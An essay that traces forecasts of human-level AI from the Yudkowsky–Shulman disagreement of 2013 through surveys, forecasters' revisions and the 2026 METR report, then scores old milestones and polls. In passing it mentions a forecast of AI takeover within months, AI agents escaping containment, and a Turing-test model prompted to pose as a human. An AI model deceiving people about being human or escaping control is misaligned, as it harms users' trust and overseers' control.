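Yet he did have a median estimate. He had told an interviewer on another occasion that he had no logical way of knowing the timescale and was reluctant to make one up, and readers discussed whether this was consistent with his other statements. One recalled him saying that he spent about half of his planning effort on scenarios before 2040 or so and half on later ones. Another replied that a 50% chance before 2040 did not sound like great uncertainty, because the more widely people spread their probability, the less of it falls in the next few decades.

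Yudkowsky accepted in the paper that "I don't know" still has to correspond to some probability distribution, and that his and Shulman's were too far apart to ignore. In an invented example of how much two uncertain people can disagree, each has a log-normal distribution for the wait for human-level AI, counted from 2013, with about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is between half and twice the median. The median is 22 years for Yudkowsky and 67 for Shulman.

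| Human-level AI by | Curve with median 2035 | Curve with median 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 45% | 4% |
| 2045 | 71% | 14% |
| 2080 | 95% | 50% |
| 2100 | 98% | 65% |
| 2120 | 99% | 75% |

Both curves spread the date of human-level AI over several decades. Two-thirds of the probability falls between 2024 and 2057 on the first curve, and between about 2047 and 2147 on the second. But the chance of human-level AI within twenty years is eleven times higher on the first. Yudkowsky treated 2120 as a very surprising date, but it is much less surprising on the second curve, where there is a one-in-four chance that human-level AI arrives even later. The two men's real estimates would have had different shapes, and wider curves would overlap more.

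The twenty-year figures matter most to anyone choosing between research and training. Yudkowsky had said that if he shared Shulman's median estimate, he would move nearly all of his time and funding to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), buy more cryonics coverage, write much more about engineered diseases and global warming, and address any work on Friendly AI mainly to his successors.

In a draft of the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that his median was "more like 2035" and Shulman's "more like 2080". A reader asked whether an explicit calculation supported the first date and how wide the range around it was. Yudkowsky offered to remove both years and say only that the two medians were 45 years apart, as the final version does. He called the timing of the intelligence explosion "an important probability distribution, but still a huge distraction." The reader answered that the date affected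 how he divided resources between CFAR and MIRI, so it might be worth making the calculation explicit and letting others examine it.

Yudkowsky's view has some merit, since a question can be extremely important and still be a bad use of research time if nobody can make progress on it. He listed other questions he thought more tractable, such as how fast an AI near human level would improve itself. But the reader had the better argument about this number, because Yudkowsky was already using a date to decide how to spend his time, and by his own account a different one would have changed that decision almost completely. Writing down the reasons for 2035 would have taken much less work than building a model of the future, and it would have let others see which reasons the disagreement with Shulman depended on.

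### Whether there was an institutional estimate

Joshua Fox, another commenter under ahartell's post, was puzzled that this discussion was only happening then. He had assumed that the institute's core researchers would have "long since Aumannated" on a question so central to their work. The word refers to a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. If two perfectly rational people start from the same prior beliefs, and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their probabilities must be the same, because each person's estimate is evidence for the other.

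Yudkowsky replied, "Maybe I was absent from the office that day?" He had not heard the 2083 estimate before, and it was outside the range he thought they had converged on. But Shulman wrote that they had discussed timelines "to this effect" the year before. Either way, Yudkowsky did not know a leading colleague's view on timelines, even though the organisation he had founded was very small and, by his own account, timelines should decide how he spent most of its money.

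Real people don't meet the theorem's conditions, so a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that either man was stubborn. They may have started from different beliefs about how technology develops, which exchanging medians could not have settled. But a sensible person who learns that a well-informed colleague's median differs from theirs by 45 years should usually move their own at least a little toward it, and should certainly widen their range.

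Other people at the two institutes had positions that were hard to place between these two dates. Sotala explained in the thread why he suspected that AGI *might* arrive before 2100, which doesn't sound like a median of 2035. His reason was progress on brain implants, which had already replaced parts of the hippocampus and cerebellum in rats. If such implants became routine, scientists could also use them to record the activity around them and work out how the rest of the brain functioned. He imagined that this would lead first to an emulated cat and then to AI that used improved versions of the same algorithms, but he left the number of years for each step as $X$ and $Y$.

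Commentators outside the institute were more willing to name a year. Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?*, posted on the institute's blog in May 2013, begins with a list of them. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* thought that AI would be as smart as humans by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed. That date matched the combined median in Müller and Bostrom's poll and was close to Yudkowsky's estimate, but it was decades earlier than Shulman's.

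Neither institute had a useful estimate of its own. The closest was the claim that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, which Muehlhauser and Salamon could make without choosing between the two medians. On the invented curves above, the chance by that year is 98% for the earlier median and 65% for the later one, and most people would call either substantial. The statement that the Singularity Institute expected AI around 2035 describes Yudkowsky's view and leaves out Shulman's. At FHI, Armstrong's range included both medians, and Sandberg's curve was for emulation only.

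The thread didn't settle their disagreement. In the final version of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI published that September, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still trying to work out with Shulman why their medians were 45 years apart.

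## How estimates moved from 2015 to December 2026

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues sent a survey to the researchers who had published the year before at NIPS and ICML, two of the main conferences on machine learning. About one in five replied, or 352 people. This avoided one weakness of the earlier polls, which had included people because they attended a conference on AGI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2061, later than the median of any group in Müller and Bostrom's poll. The definition was also stricter, requiring unaided machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

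The survey asked some respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined 50% date was 2138. That is 77 years after the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap is hard to explain, since an employer could automate any job once such machines existed. The exact years therefore deserve little trust. Changes in the answers to one question are more informative, but even those can mislead. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the same people again in 2019, the respondents' combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Three years without much progress would push a forecast back a little, but hardly by fourteen years, and machine learning did advance in that time, so much of the change was probably noise.

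The large move came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. When Grace's group repeated its survey in 2022, the estimate was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. In autumn 2023, with 2,778 respondents, it was 2047. The estimated date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

In 2013, Shulman had wanted to hear from a panel of proven forecasters. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute came fairly close to that. Its participants included "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and it asked when Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median was 2081, two years before Shulman's 2083.

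Superforecasters' record on AI since then has been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. These results weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters on this subject, although they cover only short-range forecasts, and accuracy over 18 months may not carry over to 18 years.

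Within five years, the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about fifty years to about five, according to a graph that Ord reproduces. Metaculus defines AGI by an odd mix of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a model car.

### Forecasters who published their revisions

Surveys mix together different people each time, but a few forecasters have recorded how their own estimates changed, which makes it easier to see why. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, traces the median estimates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the best-known model of the period in 2020.

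| Stated in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | | |
| 2020 | about 2050, then 2030 by November | | about 2052 |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2023 | 2027 | | about 2036 |
| 2024 | 2027 | 2038, then 2032 by December | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |

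The columns aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotra's 2020 and 2022 estimates are for "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and her 2023 estimate is for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Some early entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, comes from a 30% chance by 2040 that he entered on Metaculus. His 2030 was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI.

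Cotra's model compared the computation needed to train a transformative AI with several quantities from biology. It gave a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The dates were this late partly because Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than later data suggested. Two years later, Cotra put the chance at 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040.

Lifland began near Karnofsky's view, which was a bit more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He also discounted what AI safety people said because he thought the field selects for short timelines. In 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how fast models would improve on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. By April 2025 his median was 2031, 29 years earlier than it had been four years before.

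Kokotajlo's median then moved two to three years later over roughly the course of 2025. AI Futures Project attributes the change to corrections in its forecasting model, to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then to early results from a new model. Newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the old *most likely* year, 2027, with a new median.

Other people were also moving their estimates later. Companies had trained "reasoning models" to work through problems step by step, and these had become much better at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. The gains had not suddenly spread to tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* reports that a senior employee of an AI company had regarded such a spillover as one plausible route to very rapid gains, but now thought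 it was basically ruled out. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked at the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. This length was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Progress was faster than before, but Greenblatt had thought a much larger jump was possible, and it hadn't come.

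The people who gave estimates from 2009 to 2014 have mostly stopped giving medians. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he considered naming particular years harmful to clear thinking, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, treats the timing as much harder to predict than the outcome. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100 in a bet, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is weaker evidence about his timeline than it seems, because even someone who gave the catastrophe no chance could treat it as a loan of $100 at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

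Shulman argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies were increasing computation too fast to sustain for long, so the chance of human-level AI was concentrated in the years before the increase slowed. In 2013, an expected slowdown in hardware had been one of his main reasons for predicting a late date. Bostrom said in 2025 that we could no longer rule out human-level AI within even a year or two.

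### The turn in 2026

The longer timelines of 2025 were already out of date while people were still explaining them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin calls his earlier account of them perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. Coding agents released late in 2025 turned out to be good enough for programmers to hand them whole projects.

Cotra's predictions for 2026, made in January, included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by December and a 5% chance of AI that dominates top experts. The median forecast for software was that by year's end the best model would manage tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecast already looked much too conservative. A model released that winter could manage tasks estimated to take a person 12 hours, though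 the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* roughly doubled an estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. The models' abilities were more uneven than forecast. On large software tasks that are easy to check, they could handle jobs around 20 times longer than on the usual test suite, compared with a forecast of about 4 times. In July Wiblin judged that his own timeline had shortened by about a year since January, and that this was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely.

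A simple calculation from August shows how a forecaster gets from present-day evidence to a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

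$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 4.2 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

and so the date is May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which is about what surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, the date is late 2027. With ten months it is early 2030. None of the inputs is easy to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards, while the average answer in Anthropic's own survey was 4.

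Their full forecasts covered a much wider range of dates than this arithmetic gives. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Since August the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it. The polls of 2011 to 2013 had a similar condition, that no catastrophe would disrupt progress.

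### The METR report of November 2026

On 5 November METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as before, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

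Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it may sound next to claims that AI makes programmers several times more productive. A model's capability depends on training computation multiplied by the gains from better methods. If better methods supplied between half and two-thirds of past growth, and training computation keeps growing at the old rate, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

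Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on

$$\sqrt{\text{research labour} \times \text{experiment computation}},$$

and labour alone has to rise by the *square* of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. The easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra arrives at about 10 times, very uncertainly. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

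If this continues to compound, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Most of their simple extrapolations of the new trend put the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate for November, gave a median of February 2027.

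The table sets out the group's latest forecasts, along with one from Scott Alexander's blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Milestone | What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 50% by November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland), as of August 2026 |
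| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 (all the authors), as of November 2026 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author, as of November 2026 |
| AGI, in Alexander's sense | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

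Within three months of his August forecast, Lifland had changed his mind and thought a milestone harder than the Automated Coder would probably arrive in 2027.

Others moved in the same direction. Davidson (2026) shifted strongly towards shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report*, and more moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In March, Christiano had already placed events at around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021.

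Outsiders have reason to be cautious about this agreement, because all of these people were reacting to one report about one company. METR's researchers said that the redactions covered most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. The forecasters also know one another, so their views may not be independent. Cotra works at METR, though she did not work on that report, and she thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. The overlap between the two institutes before 2014 raised the same problem. Still, the group had published probabilities beforehand, and the estimate was much faster than they had thought likely, so they had good reason to revise their forecasts.

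### Why some people still expect decades

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became uncomfortable with what people were concluding from them (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait typically think the hard part comes after that, when a system that is superb at AI research has to become superb at everything else and needs data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence about that later step.

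Karthik Tadepalli also suspects that computation for experiments explains part of the speed-up. Under Cotra's formula, quadrupling that computation would double the rate of discovery without any help from AI. Each such gain costs money and doesn't produce further gains, so the frightening extrapolations would be somewhat less convincing.

The objection about data is the stronger of the two, because it doesn't depend on what METR redacted. Wiblin gives it more detail. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the result. Outsiders don't know how far the gains carry over to open-ended work, such as running a shop, which models still do badly. If they carry over only weakly, AI could be superhuman at programming for years while remaining mediocre at management.

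Wiblin also doubts that anyone knows how many of a research company's skills AI must master before it can improve itself without people. Some, such as original insight or learning from few examples, may be hard to train with current methods. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its rate of progress, because experiments would still be limited by the supply of chips. By 2030, the AI industry will also be using so much of the world's chip production that it can no longer grow by taking chips from phones and games. In July, Wiblin therefore still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s. Alexander adds that progress could be harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, since there is less expert work to learn from.

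The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting them, and argue that people and institutions limit the speed of the last two. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Much knowledge also comes only from trying things in the world, which more intelligence doesn't necessarily speed up.

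This is compatible with quite early dates for the technology itself. Alexander's median is 2034 for AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but he gives only a 50% chance that it will be doing half of them within ten years after that. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI can organise its own adoption. A firm that buys computers needs technicians, security staff and training, but a capable enough AI could supply all of these itself.

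Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize after working at the research group Epoch AI, also argued for long timelines on grounds of capability. He doubted that software research could accelerate sharply without much more computation, and thought AI was further from ordinary competence at long, messy tasks than its success in mathematics and coding suggested. His median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. That answer would have been unremarkable in Müller and Bostrom's poll, but by 2025 it made him a leading representative of long timelines.

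## How the old estimates compare with AI progress by December 2026

People still dispute whether human-level AI has arrived, but parts of the old polls are easier to check. Participants at the 2009 AGI conference also gave dates for some narrower achievements. FHI asked guests at its 2011 conference what achievement would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. The 2012–13 poll defined its target by the jobs people do, and several groups now test AI on paid work.

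### The milestones of 2009

The earliest median date in the 2009 estimates was 2030, for a 50% chance of third-grade ability, which AI Impacts describes as passing an online third-grade test. Language models were slow to become reliable at this kind of work. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years ago people were mocking the best models because they couldn't consistently multiply numbers. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best secondary-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone started playing around with them.

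Such a model would probably pass any on-screen test for nine-year-olds, so AI reached this milestone at least four or five years before the median date. The respondent who thought a program might pass the exam without being as intelligent as a child may still have been right, because a nine-year-old can also get dressed and cross a road, which no exam tests.

The estimate gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran what is usually considered the standard version. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through an online service that pays research participants. In 1,023 games, judges picked the best of the four systems,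 OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the judges found the model more convincing than the people it was compared with.

The model needed about a page of instructions to pass. Jones and Bergen told it to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. When they told it only to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background information, it won just 36% of its games. One of the experts polled in 2009 had said that a machine would have to "skillfully hide" its mental superiority to pass. The pollsters wrote in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that there was no compelling reason to spend time and money on developing that ability.

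The study doesn't show that AI has reached the milestone as the pollsters meant it, because they told participants who asked that they should imagine an hour's conversation. The typical game in the study was eight messages long. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange or used a known trick for making a chatbot drop its instructions, and an hour would leave much more time for such tactics. The pollsters worried that a chatbot might survive five minutes on tricks alone. The study is fairly reassuring on this point, since ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, lost about three games in four. A model from late 2026 would probably do better than GPT-4.5, but whether it would last an hour against a determined judge is a guess.

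Nobel-quality science had the latest of the three dates, 2045. Mathematics, where AI has advanced most, has no Nobel prize, and its nearest equivalent is the Fields Medal. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) classifies 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. At least three are at "Fields Medal level". The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing time and cost, very roughly, between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on fewer than one in ten, which would still be an extraordinary record for a person. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, but Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

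Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' reactions from that week. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own, borrowed from another branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. His example partly supports the common criticism that language models only recombine what people have already written, but he also says that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again, and he calls the solutions deeply creative.

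The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Nobody had to understand its 17 million lines to certify it. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code. They also ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false result.

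A certificate shows that a theorem is true, but prizes usually reward ideas that other people can use. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. Even so, solving the most famous problem in mathematics is clearly work of Nobel quality. There is less evidence of such work in the fields that have Nobel prizes, where much of the winning work depends on experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's newest public model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. That is a good start, but much less than AI has done in mathematics.

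Nobel-quality work came 19 years before its median date if mathematics counts, and the Turing test was passed 15 years early if a five-minute test counts. Those are big gaps, but the 2009 experts had given the early dates enough probability that these results are not shocking. A straight line between their 10% and 50% dates gives a 30% chance of third-grade ability by the end of 2025, a 20% chance of passing the Turing test by then, and a 20% chance of Nobel-quality work by the end of 2026.

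The experts' estimates were less accurate about the time between milestones. Their medians put 15 years between a nine-year-old's schoolwork and Nobel-quality science, whereas AI went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. If only the hour-long conversation counts as a Turing test, the respondents who thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than passing the test may have been right.

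### Five years to go

In 2011, FHI asked what milestone would put human-level AI within five years, and Sandberg and Bostrom printed 24 answers. Ten mention animal-level intelligence or brain emulation, with animals ranging from mice and rats to dogs, crows and apes. The table gives a selection.

| Milestone suggested in 2011 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test | Done for five-minute conversations, in 2025 |
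| AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones | Done for solving open problems, in 2026 |
| An AI that is a human-level AI researcher | Not yet, though some forecasters expect it in 2027 |
| Intelligence equal to that of a child of seven or eight | Far ahead in schoolwork, behind in much of what a child does physically |
| Emulating the brain of a mouse, a dog or a monkey | Not done for any of them |
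| Agreement that people understand the brain's core algorithms | No |

Whether AI meets the entry on mathematicians depends on what their job includes. djbinder calls AI superhuman at solving open problems, and counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to other people. The Riemann proof is the most famous result but not the best evidence, because an expert guided the model through months of repeated work. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt, which sounds much more like the work of an AI mathematician. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders can't tell how much help the other prompts contained.

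Two of the 2011 answers can now be converted into dates. One person would have expected human-level AI within five years of a machine passing the Turing test or the emulation of a primate's brain. If the 2025 study counts as passing the Turing test, the five years end in early 2030. Another person listed several milestones, any of which would be enough, including AI mathematicians equal to the best humans. Counting from the autumn of 2026, that gives 2031. Both dates are about twenty years before the group's median of 2050, but both people may have expected the milestones themselves to come late, so they weren't necessarily optimists in 2011. The poll was anonymous, so nobody can look up what dates they gave.

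One respondent wrote, presumably as a joke, that the milestone had already passed, since otherwise nobody would have funded the discussion. Taken literally, this would mean that human-level AI existed by January 2016, but nobody in the poll gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2030.

Computer scientists who doubted the whole idea had a similar list. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, many of them said an AI takeover couldn't come without warning. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents were escaping containment and hacking websites together, and AI was solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. OpenAI's solution to one Millennium Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, had come out a week before Aaronson wrote. Williams reports that Alpöge and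 Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem in November, on the day of the Riemann proof.

Aaronson harshly criticizes people who keep replacing each sign of human-level AI with a new one as soon as AI produces it. That criticism is fair for anyone who named the Millennium Problems as a sign and now dismisses them. It doesn't settle whether the kind of AI defined in the 2012–13 poll exists, because Müller and Bostrom fixed their definition in advance and mathematics is only one profession.

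### Most human professions

Müller and Bostrom required a "high-level machine intelligence" to match or outdo a typical human in most professions. They remarked that such a machine could very likely pass a classic Turing test. But a machine can chat convincingly for five minutes without being able to do an accountant's job.

Two recent tests come closer to paid work. The first is the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients have paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for two other leading models.

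A model at the level of a typical professional would score about 50%, or somewhat more if there are ties, because a judge comparing the work of two equally good designers would rate each at least as good as the other about half the time. At 41.3%, the best model is already fairly close to the humans in the comparison on average, though it may still fail badly on some kinds of project and win easily on others.

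In the other test, staff at the research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks from their own jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average. By November the best score had risen to 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings.

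Hong and colleagues also explain why ordinary benchmarks make AI look readier for work than it is. Designers often calibrate these tests against earlier AI rather than people, and choose tasks that are easy to grade. Companies sometimes train models for a particular test. The top two models on Epoch's benchmark index were roughly tied, but they finished 17 points apart on Epoch's real tasks.

There is a decent case that AI already meets, or nearly meets, the poll's definition. The definition requires the level of a typical human, and an employee at a selective research group is well above that. The poll also asked when such a machine would *exist*, whether or not anyone could buy it. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, so tests of public models may understate what the companies have. Mollick (2026), who used the newest public model before its release, calls it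 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, under a definition that requires AGI to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer.

The case against it is stronger, and much of it is in the same essay. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out work with the physical world and with other people, and therefore most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Even within those limits, he finds important areas where the model does much worse than people. The natural reading of "most human professions" includes jobs such as caring for patients on a ward, which a model can't do just by getting better at spreadsheets.

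A profession is also more than a series of separate projects. Suppose, for illustration, that every job consists of ten different tasks and that a model can do 90% of all tasks, spread at random over the jobs. It can then do all ten tasks in only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the jobs. To do all ten in half of the jobs, it would need to handle about 93% of the tasks. The last few per cent are therefore very valuable, and a model can be useful in nearly every office without being able to replace the typical person in most of them.

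Some of the evidence against human-level AI is already dated. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models had scored below 25% on job tasks in a Berkeley study of more than 50 industries. Because the freelance scores changed so much within about a year, a result from before the autumn models is weak evidence about AI's abilities in December.

The 2012–13 definition is probably not met, though it would be much closer if Müller and Bostrom had written "most desk jobs". The 2011 definition covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", so it doesn't require a body. The public models still don't meet it, because the Epoch trial showed that they can't yet plan a research project to an employer's satisfaction.

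### Scoring a date

Because the polls gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates, it is possible to work out in advance how well each would do if human-level AI arrived in a given year. With straight lines between the dates, the chance in the 2012–13 poll rises from 10% in 2022 to 50% in 2040, or about 2.2 points a year. By the end of 2026 the chance is

$$10\% + 4 \times 2.2\% \approx 19\%.$$

In the 2011 poll, the date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2028, so a straight line to that date has to start from zero in 2011. The chance then grows by about 0.6 percentage points a year and reaches about 9% by the end of 2026. On these estimates, the probability that human-level AI arrives in 2027 is 0.6% for the 2011 poll and 2.2% for the other poll.

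The squared error that scored the *Jeopardy!* forecasts isn't much use for this. Applied to these two probabilities it gives 0.96 and 0.99, which look almost the same although one is nearly four times the other. The logarithmic score works better. If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to what actually happened, the score is

$$S = \log_2 p.$$

A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and every other score is negative. Each point lower means the forecaster gave the actual outcome half the probability. Someone who gave it no chance at all scores minus infinity. This is harsh but reasonable, because no evidence could have changed that person's mind.

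The logarithm has another advantage, which is that it rewards honesty. Take a forecaster who believes that something has a 20% chance. An honest answer of 20% gives an expected score of

$$0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 0.8 \log_2 0.8 \approx -0.72.$$

If the same person exaggerates and says 50%, the expected score falls to −1. Saying 5% to look cautious gives about −0.92. The expected score is highest when the person reports the probability they actually believe.

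The table applies this to three possible arrival years. It uses the 2009 poll's dates for the Turing test and for Nobel-quality science separately, since either might stand in for human-level AI. The last row is for someone who knows nothing and gives each year from 2012 to 2111 a 1% chance.

| Forecast | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2.0%, score −5.6 | 2.0%, score −5.6 | 1.1%, score −6.5 |
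| AGI-09, Nobel-quality science | 1.6%, score −6.0 | 1.6%, score −6.0 | 0.7%, score −7.1 |
| FHI conference, 2011 | 0.6%, score −7.4 | 1.8%, score −5.8 | 0.4%, score −8.0 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2.2%, score −5.5 | 2.2%, score −5.5 | 1.1%, score −6.5 |
| Equal chances for 100 years | 1.0%, score −6.6 | 1.0%, score −6.6 | 1.0%, score −6.6 |

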